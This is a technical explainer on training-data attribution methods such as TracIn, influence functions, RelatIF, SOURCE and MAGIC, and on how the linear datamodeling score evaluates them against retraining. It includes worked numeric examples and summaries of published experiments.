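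How well a method finds label errors is related to how accurate a model is after retraining without the examples the method flags, but not closely enough for one test to replace the other. Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, added label errors to eight language-understanding tasks and fine-tuned several language models of up to 7 billion parameters. They removed the 30% of training examples with the lowest influence on a validation set and retrained. For a single-checkpoint version of TracIn applied to different groups of layers, the share of planted errors removed had a rank correlation of 0.4 to 0.6 with the retrained model's accuracy. On Llama-3.2 1B, none of the influence methods did better than removing examples at random, even when they caught a large share of the errors.

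### Large gradients and unhelpful explanations

The scores between different images look sensible at first sight. Pruthi and colleagues applied TracIn to a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and, as illustrations rather than an evaluation, showed three proponents and three opponents for each of five test images. The opponents of a church were castles, and those of a Boston terrier were French bulldogs. A chameleon's opponents included the agama, a similar lizard, but also broccoli and jackfruit. The network had mistaken a microphone for a band-aid, and the microphone's top proponents were microphones of a different style, which suggested adding more training images like the test image.

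The proponents mostly had the same label as the test image, but this is almost automatic when the scores come from the last layer. The layer's score is (δ · δ′)(x · x′), and in a ResNet the inputs x are never negative, so the sign depends only on the errors δ. If two images have the same label, both errors are negative at that class and positive or zero at every other, so their dot product cannot be negative. If the labels differ, the dot product is usually negative. Koh and Liang found the same pattern when they left the inverse Hessian out of their test on 1s and 7s. An ImageNet list is therefore more informative about which images rank highest within the right class and which other classes supply the opponents.

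Before displaying these lists, Pruthi and colleagues removed the training images that the network misclassified. Misclassified examples have a high loss and therefore a large gradient, so they would otherwise have appeared as strong proponents or opponents of many unrelated test examples. The researchers also removed misclassified examples for a classifier of Wikipedia articles. The remaining opponents of an article on a Spanish prime minister included articles on artists who had also been politicians.

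The product of two gradients equals their lengths multiplied by the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose the test example's gradient is (1, 0), a mislabelled training example's is (3, 30) and an ordinary one's is (1, 0.1). The products are 3 and 1, so the mislabelled example ranks higher, although its gradient is almost at right angles to the test example's. A training step on the mislabelled example does lower the test loss three times as much. But most of that step moves the model in directions unrelated to the test example, and the same training example will score highly for many other test examples.

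Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020), in *RelatIF*, measured how often this happens with influence functions, which contain the same two gradients as TracIn. They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and listed the five most helpful training images for each of 10,000 test images. The lists had 50,000 places but contained only 4,869 different images. On average, the network gave these images a probability of just 0.511 for their labels. Someone debugging the data may want to see such images, but a user who asks why the network recognised a frog learns little from an outlier that also ranks highly for hundreds of other images.

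TracIn ranks influential examples too low when their gradients are small. Hammoudeh and Lowd's *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* describes a network trained to tell frogs from airplanes, using 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs and 150 handwritten zeros from MNIST labelled "airplane". Without the zeros, the network classified new zeros as airplanes about half the time. With them, it always did, so the added zeros almost certainly caused those predictions. Yet none of the standard methods consistently placed zeros among the five most influential images for a test zero, and the influence function even ranked frogs highest. The zeros were easy to learn and reinforced one another, so their losses were often several orders of magnitude below those of the photographs, and their gradients were correspondingly small. TracInCP did best of these methods,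 presumably because it includes early checkpoints from before the network had learned the zeros well.

### Dividing by the size of the gradient

The simplest remedy is to divide out both lengths and keep only the cosine. At a single checkpoint, with g for the training gradient and g′ for the test gradient, the score becomes

cosine(z, z′) = g · g′ / (‖g‖ ‖g′‖)

In the example above, the mislabelled image now scores 0.10 and the ordinary one 0.995.

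RelatIF reaches a similar formula from a different question. Suppose training may change the parameters by only a small distance r. Which training example should we reweight to change the test loss the most? Write I(z, z′) for the influence function without its factor of 1/n, g′ᵀH⁻¹g. Adding a weight ε to z moves the parameters by ε‖H⁻¹g‖ and the test loss by εI(z, z′). The limit r allows a weight of r/‖H⁻¹g‖, so the best choice is the example with the largest absolute value of

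I(z, z′) / ‖H⁻¹g‖

A second version limits the expected squared change in the model's losses instead, and divides by the square root of the example's self-influence:

I(z, z′) / √I(z, z)

Both versions are cosines, but the second uses the inverse curvature to measure angles. In the CIFAR-10 test, the five-image lists from RelatIF contained about 26,430 different images, and the network gave these images an average probability of 0.928.

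Renormalised influence applies the same idea to TracInCP by dividing at every checkpoint:

Σ (ηᵢ/b) gᵢ · gᵢ′ / (‖gᵢ‖ ‖gᵢ′‖), over the checkpoints i = 1 to k

where gᵢ and gᵢ′ are the two gradients at checkpoint i and b is the batch size. Dividing by the test gradient would make no difference to a ranking from one checkpoint. With several it stops the checkpoint where the test loss was highest from dominating the sum. In the frog and airplane experiment, all the renormalised methods consistently ranked zeros in the top five places, and renormalised TracInCP did best overall.

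But gradient descent takes a longer step on an example with a longer gradient, and cosine similarity ignores that length. Two training images of frogs with parallel gradients get the same cosine even if one changed the network's parameters ten times as much. Barshan and colleagues checked this by retraining a logistic regression on MNIST without the top-ranked example for each of 100 test images. Removing the example ranked highest by the influence function changed the parameters about ten times as much as removing the one ranked highest by RelatIF. The high-loss examples did have a larger effect on the model as a whole, and RelatIF ranks them lower by design.

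The renormalised sum also can't be used to find mislabelled data through self-influence. The cosine between a gradient and itself is always 1, so every training example gets the same self-influence. The second version of RelatIF avoids this problem because it divides self-influence by its own square root, which preserves the ranking.

Dividing by gradient length mostly does better in removal tests. Hammoudeh and Lowd pre-trained networks on eight CIFAR-10 classes and fine-tuned them to tell the other two apart. They chose test images that the fine-tuned networks got wrong 10% to 20% of the time, then repeated the fine-tuning without the training images that each method ranked highest. Across five pairs of classes, removing images by the renormalised rankings, which divide by length, raised the error rate on the chosen test images at least as much as using the original rankings, whatever fraction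 they removed.

The evidence from language models is less consistent. Isonuma and Titov trained a model with 125 million parameters on eight collections of text, then retrained it with each collection left out in turn. They compared the measured effect of each removal with an estimate from the final checkpoint. Replacing the gradient product with the cosine improved the correlation in five of six comparisons, including from 0.16 to 0.45 for false answers to questions. In the sixth, on toxic text, the correlation fell from −0.25 to −0.34. Even with the cosine, the correlation was negative in three of the six comparisons. These correlations are noisy because each is based on only eight collections.

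### The choice of layer

Gradient length also varies between layers. In one of Hammoudeh and Lowd's experiments, the first and last layers of an image network held 0.04% of the parameters but accounted for more than half of the gradient's length on the images they studied. A score computed from all the layers may therefore mainly reflect those two. Hammoudeh and Lowd instead divide each layer's gradient by its length before combining the layers, and this method usually performed best in the removal tests.

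Yeh and colleagues give another reason to distrust the last layer. Consider a *bias*, a number that a layer adds to its output whatever the input is. Every training example pulls on it, some up and some down, so it may barely move even though the individual gradients are large. The pulls give every example a large score but explain little of what the network learned. Yeh and colleagues call this *cancellation* and measure it for a set of parameters W with the ratio

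C(W) = (total length of the examples' gradients, times the learning rate) / (distance that W moved)

summing the top and bottom over the checkpoints. In a small news classifier, 102 of the 21,222 parameters outside the word embeddings were biases. Their gradients were larger in total than those of all the weights, yet they moved only about a sixth as far. Leaving them out nearly doubled the effect of removing TracIn's top proponents.

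They argue that later layers suffer more from cancellation because different examples use the same features there. The results for the news classifier, without the biases, broadly fit this argument. The last two columns give the average change in the prediction for the correct class after retraining, which should be negative for proponents and positive for opponents.

| Layers used for TracIn | Cancellation ratio | Proponents removed | Opponents removed |
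|---|---|---|---|
| First (word embeddings) | 1,863 | −0.077 | +0.045 |
| Second | 2,019 | −0.075 | +0.022 |
| Third | 3,126 | +0.012 | +0.006 |
| Last | 2,966 | −0.016 | −0.032 |
| All | 2,368 | −0.065 | +0.046 |

Removing the opponents picked by last-layer scores made the prediction worse. The gap between last-layer and embedding scores was larger on the language model BERT, fine-tuned to recognise toxic comments. In a test on 40 comments, removing between 10 and 100 proponents and retraining ten times at each setting lowered the prediction by an average of 0.013 with last-layer scores and 0.100 with embedding scores. Even with a crude score that replaced the last layer's measure of similarity with word overlap, the prediction fell by 0.067. Word overlap did no better than the last layer at a task where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another and a single "not" can reverse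 the answer, but the embedding scores still worked well.

Vitel and Chhabra dispute the explanation and part of the advice. In their filtering tests, a layer's cancellation ratio correlated only weakly (−0.3 to 0.3) with accuracy after retraining. The embedding layer gave TracIn its best results on RoBERTa-Large, the oldest of their models, but the early and middle attention layers generally did better on the larger models. These findings do not flatly contradict those of Yeh and colleagues, who removed examples to change one prediction at a time, whereas Vitel and Chhabra were cleaning a dataset for a whole validation set.

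Both studies found that the last layer performs poorly when scores are added up in the usual way. Vitel and Chhabra also tried voting, where each validation example counts as a vote for the training examples with the lowest influence on it. On the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral, this moved TracIn's last-layer scores from twelfth place to first in their ranking of methods and layers. Voting uses only the order of the scores, so a few very large ones cannot dominate the result. The gradient-size problem may therefore explain some of the last layer's poor results.

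### Stability from run to run

A ranking is of limited use if training again with a different random seed would change it. Hammoudeh and Lowd warn in their survey that the seed alone can change an example's influence significantly. *Make Every Example Count* (2023) examines how stable and useful self-influence is on noisy language datasets.

*f-INE* (2025) measures how much scores between different examples vary across random seeds. It introduces a method designed to withstand training randomness and compares it with LESS, the version of TracIn for Adam, over three seeds. For each example, it divides the standard deviation of the three scores by the absolute value of their mean. Averaged over the full dataset, this ratio was 64% lower for the new method, so the LESS scores varied almost three times as much relative to their size. Self-influence may be steadier because it adds up squares.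 Scores between different examples add up positive and negative terms, so their mean can be near zero, which inflates the ratio.

Self-influence can still depend heavily on when checkpoints are saved. In the frog and airplane experiment, the median loss on the 150 zeros varied by seven orders of magnitude within the third epoch. Squaring the gradients makes such swings even larger, so a score from a single checkpoint could be almost arbitrary. Using more checkpoints helps, and averaging over several training runs would help further, but would use up much of the computation that TracIn saves.

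### Reading a high self-influence

Up to 6,000 of the 10,000 images at the top of TracIn's CIFAR-10 ranking had their original labels. The mislabelling test counts these as false alarms, but some were probably frogs unlike any others in the training set, and others so blurred that they could pass for a different animal. Rare, hard and mislabelled images can all have large gradients because the rest of the data does not lead the network to their labels. The score cannot separate these cases, but a person looking at the image often can, so the ranking works well as a list of images to check. Deleting the top-ranked images without checking them would remove errors but also rare examples, which Feldman and Zhang expect to be worth memorising.

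An example can have high self-influence without being isolated. When Pruthi and colleagues applied TracIn to a model of California house prices, the highest self-influences came from densely populated areas and the lowest from sparsely populated ones. They interpret high self-influence as a likely sign of memorisation, which they consider reasonable where houses are dense but harmful where they are sparse.

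TracIn self-influence can be a misleading sign of memorisation. An image that the network never fits keeps a large gradient at every checkpoint, so its self-influence is high. But its Feldman and Zhang memorisation score is close to zero, because the network misclassifies it whether or not it was in the training set. Conversely, if the network memorises an odd image before the first checkpoint, its TracInCP self-influence is low, because the sum includes only the small gradients that remain.

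## What the sum leaves out about training dynamics

TracIn credits a training example with the change in test loss at each step that used it. Training often continues for thousands of steps after that, each starting from parameters that the example helped to set. These later steps may reverse the change, enlarge it or adjust other parameters to compensate. The effect of removing the example depends on how much of the change is left when training ends.

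The one-parameter model from the TracIn derivation, which predicts wx, shows how much a TracIn score can differ from the effect of removing an example. Suppose we train it for 31 steps on identical copies of (1, 1), again from w = 0 at a learning rate of 0.1, and test it on that same example. Each step closes a tenth of the gap between w and 1. Ideal TracIn gives the first copy a score of 0.095 but the last only 0.00017, because little loss remains by then. Yet dropping any one copy leaves the same 30 steps, so the final loss always rises by 0.00017. The last copy's score equals the effect of removing it, since no later step alters that effect, but the first copy's score is more than 500 times too large.

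The TracIn scores add up to 0.499, the total fall in loss, as they should. The 31 removal effects add up to only about 0.005, because the remaining copies make up for any single copy that is removed.

### Following one step to the end of the run

Suppose we leave example z out of step s and keep everything else about the run the same. Step s normally subtracts (ηₛ/b)∇L(z, θₛ) on account of z, where b is the size of the minibatch. Without z, the parameters after the step differ from the original ones by

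δₛ₊₁ = (ηₛ/b) ∇L(z, θₛ)

The next step computes its gradient at these shifted parameters. If the shift is small, the gradient differs from the original one by the Hessian times the shift, so each later step t turns a shift of δₜ into

δₜ₊₁ ≈ δₜ − ηₜHₜδₜ = (I − ηₜHₜ) δₜ

Here Hₜ is the Hessian of the loss on step t's minibatch, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves any vector as it is. Number the last step of the run m. Multiplying by one such factor for every step from s + 1 to m gives the final shift, and the product of that shift with the test gradient gives the change in test loss:

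effect on z′ ≈ (ηₛ/b) ∇L(z′, θ(end)) · (I − ηₘHₘ) ··· (I − ηₛ₊₁Hₛ₊₁) ∇L(z, θₛ)

The sum of these effects over all the steps that used z is the *unrolled derivative*. The name comes from unrolling the whole run, which means writing it out as one formula, and differentiating that formula with respect to the weight of z. Hara, Nitanda and Maehara brought the formula into data attribution in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD* (2019).

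TracIn's term for the same step is (ηₛ/b) ∇L(z′, θₛ) · ∇L(z, θₛ). It omits the product of matrices, which amounts to treating the shift as unchanged by later steps, and it uses the test gradient at step s instead of at the end of the run. For the first of the 31 copies, TracIn's first-order estimate is 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1. The missing product is 0.9³⁰, or 0.042, and the test gradient shrinks from 1 to 0.038 by the end of the run. With both corrections, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.042 × 0.038 = 0.00016, close to the true value of 0.00017.

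The unrolled derivative is still an approximation, because it assumes that the shift stays small. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) proves that, under certain assumptions, the error stays bounded however long training lasts. The bound requires the learning rate to fall with the square root of the step number and its maximum to be lower for longer runs.

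### How later steps change an effect

The loss on each copy of (1, 1) has a curvature of 1, so each later step multiplies the shift by 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.9, and about 4% of it remains after 30 steps. Thirty steps on (1, −1) would pull w the other way but shrink the shift just as fast, because the curvature of this loss depends only on the input, not the label.

In a flat direction, where the curvature is zero, the factor is 1 and the whole shift remains. Suppose the model has a second parameter, which multiplies a second feature that only one training example has. No other example's loss depends on that parameter, so training on the others doesn't reverse the shift. Only further steps on the same example can shrink its earlier effects. This is one way a rare example can matter more to the final model than a common one.

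A shift grows where the loss curves downwards. With a curvature of −1, each step multiplies the shift by 1.1, so after 30 steps it is about 17 times as large. The shift also grows if the curvature exceeds 2/η (20 here), because each step then overshoots so far that the shift changes sign and becomes larger.

Later steps can also spread an example's effect to other parameters. Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, a training example with features (1, 0) raises w₁ by 0.1, and all later examples have features (1, 1). Compared with a run without the first example, w₁ is 0.09 higher and w₂ is 0.01 lower after one later step. After many steps, w₁ is 0.05 higher and w₂ is 0.05 lower, because the later examples determine only the sum of the two parameters. The original example therefore changes the prediction for a test input of (0, 1), with which it shares no feature. TracIn gives it a score of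 zero for that input because their gradients have no non-zero entry in common at any step.

### The influence function as the limit of long training

Full-batch gradient descent uses every example at every step. Suppose that the gradient of z along some direction stays at g and the curvature at h. Leaving aside the factor 1/n, the contributions of K steps to the final shift form a geometric series:

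η [1 + (1 − ηh) + ... + (1 − ηh)ᴷ⁻¹] g = g (1 − (1 − ηh)ᴷ) / h

As K grows, the power of (1 − ηh) approaches zero and the sum approaches g/h. The classical influence function computes this same shift by multiplying the gradient by the inverse Hessian. If K or h is small, the sum is close to ηKg, the result TracIn gets by replacing the product with the identity. The table gives the shift for g = 1, η = 0.1 and 30 steps.

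| Curvature | With the full product | Product replaced by identity | Influence function | Damped influence function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20 | 3 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 2.60 | 3 | 10 | 2.31 |
| 0.01 | 2.96 | 3 | 100 | 2.91 |
| 0 | 3 | 3 | infinite | 3 |

The undamped influence function is inaccurate in flat directions because it assumes the parameter has had time to move very far, while TracIn is inaccurate in steep directions, where the parameter settled long ago. The last column adds a damping constant of 1/(ηK), here ⅓, to the curvature before inverting it. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* derives this constant, which engineers otherwise have to tune by hand, from the length of training. With this damping, the influence function is roughly correct at every curvature, as long as the curvature and gradients don't change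 during training.

A test in the same paper is consistent with this. Influence functions predicted the effects of removing data better than TracIn did on networks trained close to convergence, but worse on networks trained for only three epochs.

### What the formula computes when training has not converged

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the mismatch between influence functions and leave-one-out retraining into five parts:

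- Retraining starts from random parameters, while the influence function describes a small move away from the trained ones.
- Damping holds the parameters close to where they were.
- The network had not converged, so further training would have changed it anyway.
- The formula extrapolates along a straight line.
- The software only approximates the product with the inverse Hessian.

In all the tasks they tried, from regression to language modelling, the first three parts accounted for most of the mismatch. The last two are errors in the ordinary sense, and for most networks they were at least ten times smaller. Bae and colleagues conclude that the formula accurately estimates a different quantity, which they call the *proximal Bregman response function*. It consists of the parameters θ that minimise

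(1/n) Σ D(f(θ, xᵢ), f(θ(end), xᵢ)) − εL(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θ(end)‖²

where f(θ, x) is the network's output on x, λ is the damping constant and the sum covers all n training examples. Setting ε = 1/n corresponds to removing z. The *Bregman divergence* D measures how far the new outputs are from the old ones. For squared error it is half the squared difference between them. The labels of the other training examples have dropped out, so the objective asks for a higher loss on z with as little change as possible to everything else.

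Suppose we stop the one-parameter model at w = 0.5, halfway through training on 100 copies of (1, 1). If we remove one copy and train on the other 99 to convergence, w rises to 1, but all of that change comes from the extra training. Minimising the objective above, without damping, moves w from 0.5 to 0.495, and the influence function gives the same value to three decimal places.

Bae and colleagues argue that the influence function can therefore be more useful than retraining, because the effect of extra training is only a nuisance. This argument defends the influence function well against tests that continue training from the final parameters, as Koh and Liang's did. It works less well when the standard is leave-one-out influence as defined at the start, because a network retrained from scratch for the original number of steps gets no extra training. The formula can still be used to find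 mislabelled or influential examples, but predicting how that retrained network would behave requires a different method.

Researchers have largely accepted this interpretation. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopts it for networks that have not converged, and replaces the Hessian with a damped Gauss-Newton Hessian. This matrix keeps the curvature of the loss as a function of the outputs but treats the outputs as linear in the parameters. For the usual losses it has no negative eigenvalues, so damping always makes it invertible. Barez and colleagues also report that the original influence function performs poorly in practice, and they present the proximal version as more realistic.

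### Retracing the run backwards

The most efficient way to compute the unrolled derivative is to work backwards from the end of training. The dot products of the test gradient at the final parameters with the gradients of the examples in the last minibatch give those examples' scores for the last step. Multiplying the test gradient by (I − ηₘHₘ) then gives the gradient of the final test loss with respect to the parameters just before the last step, and its dot products with the gradients of the examples in the previous minibatch give that step's scores. One pass back to the start of the run scores every training example for one test example. Each step needs a Hessian-vector product, which software can compute without building the Hessian.

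Hara and colleagues retrace training in this way, using the intermediate model from each step. They wanted to suggest examples for people to inspect and remove, and their method needs neither a convex loss nor an optimal model. The main obstacle is memory. Storing the 13,500 parameter vectors from Pruthi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 run would take around 50 gigabytes, and storing as many for a model with a billion parameters would take 54 terabytes. In 2024, the developers of SOURCE, described below, knew of exact calculations only for models with up to 300,000 parameters. For larger models, Hara and colleagues considered retracing only the last epoch, but this misses the effect of all earlier training.

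Hydra, a 2021 method, avoids the Hessian products by setting every Hessian to zero. This again replaces the product of matrices with the identity matrix, so Hydra corrects only TracIn's use of an early test gradient. In the SOURCE paper's comparison on photographs of clothing, an accurate Hessian was important for good results.

### SOURCE, with fixed curvature in each segment

*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* introduces a cheaper method called SOURCE, which divides the run into a few segments and treats the curvature, gradients and learning rate as constant within each. The geometric series above then applies to each segment. For a segment of K steps with average Hessian H, average learning rate η and average gradient g for example z, the shift that z has built up by the end of the segment is

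r = (1/n) (I − exp(−ηKH)) H⁻¹ g

Each later segment multiplies this shift by its own exp(−ηKH). The exponential approximates the repeated factor (1 − ηh)ᴷ. With a curvature of 1 and 30 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, the exponential is 0.050 and the repeated factor is 0.042. SOURCE adds up the shifts from all segments and multiplies the total by the test gradient at the end of the run, so it makes both corrections that TracIn lacks.

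Computing the exponential of a matrix with millions of rows would be infeasible without a further approximation. SOURCE uses EK-FAC, which approximates the Gauss-Newton Hessian layer by layer in a form that gives its principal directions and their curvatures. The calculation then reduces to applying a simple function to each curvature. In the main experiments, SOURCE used six checkpoints in three segments, which took about six times as much computation as an influence function with the same approximation. A variant that averages the parameters within each segment takes only three times as much as the influence function.

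The formula assumes that curvature and gradients are steady within a segment and statistically independent from step to step. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) explains that these assumptions allow the shared products to be factored out. They are least plausible early in training, when the network changes quickly. Using more segments helps but takes more computation. SOURCE doesn't require the step at which training used an example. It estimates the example's average effect over the random orders in which a segment's examples could have appeared. This average is closer to what a new training run would show, but it is no use for studying one particular step.

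Segments can also match stages of training. If engineers train a network on one dataset and then on another, SOURCE can score an example from the first stage by computing the shift it caused in the parameters during that stage and carrying that shift through the second. Influence functions cannot separate the stages, and they assume that the final parameters are optimal for both datasets, although a network often gets worse on the first while it learns the second.

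### MAGIC, an exact derivative through the whole run

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the unrolled derivative without approximating any Hessian. It fixes the starting parameters, the order of the data and every other random choice, so the same training data always produces the same network. The final test loss is then a function of the weights on the training examples, where a weight of 1 includes an example and 0 leaves it out. MAGIC differentiates this function at the original weights. To predict the effect of removing a set of examples, it adds up their derivatives and reverses the sign.

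The calculation follows each update as the optimiser made it. For Adam, it carries the running averages from step to step along with the parameters. It therefore avoids the problems that Adam and momentum cause for TracIn.

The backward pass needs the states in reverse order, and for a large model nobody can store them all. Ilyas and Engstrom use an algorithm called REPLAY, which Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, developed for this purpose. Because training is deterministic, software can recreate any state by restarting from an earlier one. Take a run of 10,000 steps and divide it into 100 segments of 100 steps each:

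1. Run the training once and save only the state at the start of each segment.
2. Load the start of the last segment, repeat its 100 steps and save every state along the way.
3. Work backwards through these 100 states, collecting each example's contribution to the derivative, then delete them.
4. Do the same for the segment before, and so on back to the start.

The computer holds at most 200 states at a time instead of 10,000, and it repeats each training step only once. Dividing the segments again saves more memory but requires more repetition. With k pieces at every level and T training steps, storage grows in proportion to k logₖT, and the number of training runs grows in proportion to logₖT.

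### Why MAGIC needs a smooth training procedure

An exact derivative is useless if it changes wildly with the data. Engstrom and colleagues found that for standard training routines the derivatives were often infinite and generally unhelpful. The product of matrices can cause this. If each later step multiplied some shift by 1.1, 13,500 steps would enlarge it to a number with more than 550 digits. The true effect of removing an example is far smaller, because the straight-line extrapolation breaks down long before that point.

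MAGIC therefore requires a *smooth* training procedure, in which a slightly larger change to the data has a proportionately larger effect. To measure smoothness, Engstrom and colleagues train a network on the original data, then with a small random change to the data, and then with twice that change. They check whether the parameters keep moving in the same direction. For a small image network on CIFAR-10, smoothness improved when they made the layers wider, scaled down the network's final output and moved the normalisation layers from after the nonlinear functions to before them. The smoothest versions were nearly as accurate as the best ones.

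As a result, MAGIC's scores may describe a slightly different network from the one an engineer would otherwise have trained. Ilyas and Engstrom's simple workaround is to train normally for a few hundred steps and treat the result as the starting point. The data from those steps then gets no scores, which is a real loss if early examples matter as much as some evidence suggests.

Even a smooth procedure gives only a slope at the original training weights. MAGIC's predictions were almost perfect for removing 1% of the data but got worse for larger removals, because the true effect is not linear. Its estimates also apply to only one specific network. Ilyas and Engstrom consider this an advantage for explaining why that network made a certain prediction, and they suggest averaging over several seeds to study what training usually produces.

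### Many test examples from few backward passes

MAGIC computes the influence of every training example on a single test example in one backward pass, using three to five times as much computation as training the network. On CIFAR-10, this took about 15 minutes on one GPU. Repeating it for 1,000 test images would take about 250 hours, as much computation as training 3,000 to 5,000 networks. Feldman and Zhang's approach also requires training thousands of networks, but it covers all the test images at once.

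*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of passes. The influences form a matrix with a row for each test example and a column for each training example. MAGIC computes one row per pass, starting from that test example's gradient. Because differentiation is linear, a pass that starts from a weighted mix of test gradients returns the same mix of rows.

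If many test examples depend on the training data in similar ways, a few mixes of their gradients can recover many rows. Suppose two rows are (3, 1) and (6, 2). A single pass that starts from the sum of the two test gradients returns (9, 3). Projecting the first row onto this direction multiplies (9, 3) by (3, 1) · (9, 3) / (9, 3) · (9, 3) = 30/90, which gives the original row, (3, 1). The same calculation recovers the second row. A row perpendicular to (9, 3), such as (1, −3), would project to zero and be lost.

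Chen and colleagues compute the projection without first knowing the row that we are trying to find. For each measurement, they follow the backward pass with a forward pass through training, which computes how the final parameters would change if the weights of the training examples changed in proportion to the measured mix. The dot product of that change with each test gradient gives the number needed for the projection, for every test example at once.

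The best choice of mixes depends on what the scores are for. MAGE is designed to keep the total error in the matrix small, so it concentrates on the directions in which the test gradients are largest, and test examples with large influences dominate. SPELL is designed for predicting the effects of removals. It first estimates the length of each row from the measurements so far, then weights all test examples equally.

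Cutting the number of backward passes tenfold makes the predictions much less accurate. With 50 backward passes for 500 CIFAR-10 images, SPELL's predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.34 with the results of retraining, compared with 0.91 for MAGIC with all 500 passes. Choosing 50 directions using the complete matrix, which nobody would have in practice, raised the correlation to only 0.39. Better mixes would therefore help little, and the main limit seems to be that the images depend on the training data in too many different ways.

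### When the network sees an example

Language models often see each piece of text only once, and when it appears in training can matter a great deal. An influence function computed from the final network cannot show this, because it gives identical copies identical scores wherever they appeared. Wang and colleagues instead estimate the effect of removing an example from the step that used it, with the rest of the training sequence unchanged.

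They replace each Hessian with a sum of products of the minibatch's own gradients. Let e(z) be the estimated shift in the final parameters from leaving z out of step s. The unrolled formula then becomes

e(z) = ηₛ ∇L(z, θₛ) − ηₛ Σ (∇L(u, θₜ) · ∇L(z, θₛ)) e(u), over all examples u that training used at later steps t

The first term is the shift immediately after step s, where the learning rate already includes division by the batch size. Each later example u removes part of this effect, and removes more if its gradient is similar to that of z. For example, a text about quantum computing loses much of its influence if many similar texts follow it, and less if few do. Wang and colleagues distinguish this from ordinary forgetting because the loss is greatest when later examples resemble the original.

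The shifts do not depend on the test example, so once the software has computed them, working backwards from the last step, each new test example requires only one gradient and a set of dot products. MAGIC needs a new pass for each test example, but it is much more exact than Wang and colleagues' method. Their method compresses the gradients by random projection, treats each layer separately and uses the formula for plain gradient descent even when the optimiser is Adam.

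Wang and colleagues applied it to the language model Pythia-410M, which they trained on 1% of the Pile, a large text collection. The average influence of a batch on the final model was very high briefly at the start, when the loss was falling quickly. It then dropped and stayed low for a long stretch before rising gradually towards the end. They explain the early peak by the large gradients at the start of training, which shrink so fast that later steps cannot fully cancel their effects. Afterwards the gradients stay similar in size, so examples used later keep more influence because fewer steps follow them.

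In the one-parameter model, the first copy of (1, 1) has the largest gradient, but it also has the most later steps to shrink its effect. These two factors balance exactly, so every copy ends up equally important. In real training they don't balance, and which one is stronger changes over time.

Wang and colleagues divided each batch's score by its learning rate, so the curve for Pythia shows influence per unit of learning rate, not the full effect of each batch. If the learning rate was low at the start and end of the run, as it is in many schedules, the curve exaggerates the peaks. In a separate experiment that gives the finding some support, they trained the same model with a method that selects useful data during training, and applied it only in the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000. The model did almost as well as with selection throughout, with less than a fifth of the extra computation.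 Selection in only the first 4% of training gave about half the benefit.

Timing affects self-influence too. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 on Wikipedia articles for three epochs, then ranked the training passages by their influence on a copy of one of those passages, which described a military video game. After the second and third epochs, the passage itself ranked first, as expected. After the first epoch, a different passage about the history of war ranked higher, because the game passage had appeared during the long stretch of low influence. A self-influence score from a single run can therefore be low because of when the example appeared in training, even if the example is unusual. Averaging over many runs with different data orders removes this effect.

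## How well attribution scores predict retraining

The most direct way to check attribution scores is to remove some training data, retrain the network and compare its new predictions with what the scores implied. Removing one example at a time is a poor test because noise between training runs usually hides the effect. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) proposed the *linear datamodeling score* (LDS), a test that removes thousands of examples at once. It is now commonly used to evaluate attribution methods.

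### The linear datamodeling score

For one test example, the procedure is:

1. Draw random subsets of the training set, all of the same size.
2. Train a network on each subset and record its output on the test example.
3. Predict the output for each subset by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in it.
4. Rank the subsets by predicted output and by actual output, and compute the correlation between the two rankings.

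In symbols, with τ(z, z′) for the attribution score of training example z and f(z′, θ(Sⱼ)) for the output of the network trained on subset Sⱼ,

LDS(z′) = rank correlation of Σ τ(z, z′), over the examples z in Sⱼ, with f(z′, θ(Sⱼ)), over the subsets j = 1 to m

The result is 1 if the rankings agree completely and about 0 if they are unrelated. A method's overall LDS is the average over many test examples.

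Suppose four training examples, A, B, C and D, have scores of 5, 2, 1 and −1. They form six subsets of two.

| Training subset | Predicted output | Output after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | 7 | 2.1 |
| A, C | 6 | 2.4 |
| A, D | 4 | 1.5 |
| B, C | 3 | 0.9 |
| B, D | 1 | 0.2 |
| C, D | 0 | 0.4 |

The scores put the top two subsets in the wrong order, and also the bottom two, which gives an LDS of 0.89.

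Park and colleagues drew 100 subsets, each with half the training set. They trained five networks on each subset and averaged the outputs, so the test took 500 training runs per dataset. They used the same networks for all 2,000 test examples. For classifiers, the output was log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct class. They used this instead of the loss because a sum of scores approximates it better.

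### What the test rewards and misses

The LDS depends only on the order of the predictions, so multiplying every score by 100 leaves it unchanged. Adding a constant to every score also leaves it unchanged, because all the subsets are the same size. For example, adding 2 to each of the four scores above turns D from an opponent into a proponent, but the LDS is still 0.89. A high LDS therefore does not show that the sizes or even the signs of the scores are right.

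A high correlation is also weak evidence that a method identifies the most influential training images. Suppose the true effects of training images on a test image add up exactly. One training image has an effect of 1, and 10,000 others have effects of size 0.1, half of them positive and half negative. An image's contribution to the variation between random subsets is proportional to the square of its effect, so the strongest image contributes 1 and the others contribute 100 in total. A method that scores the 10,000 small effects correctly but gives the strongest image zero has a correlation of 0.995 with the true outputs. A method that scores the strongest image correctly and gives every other image zero has a correlation of only 0.10, even though it is the better method for finding the most influential image.

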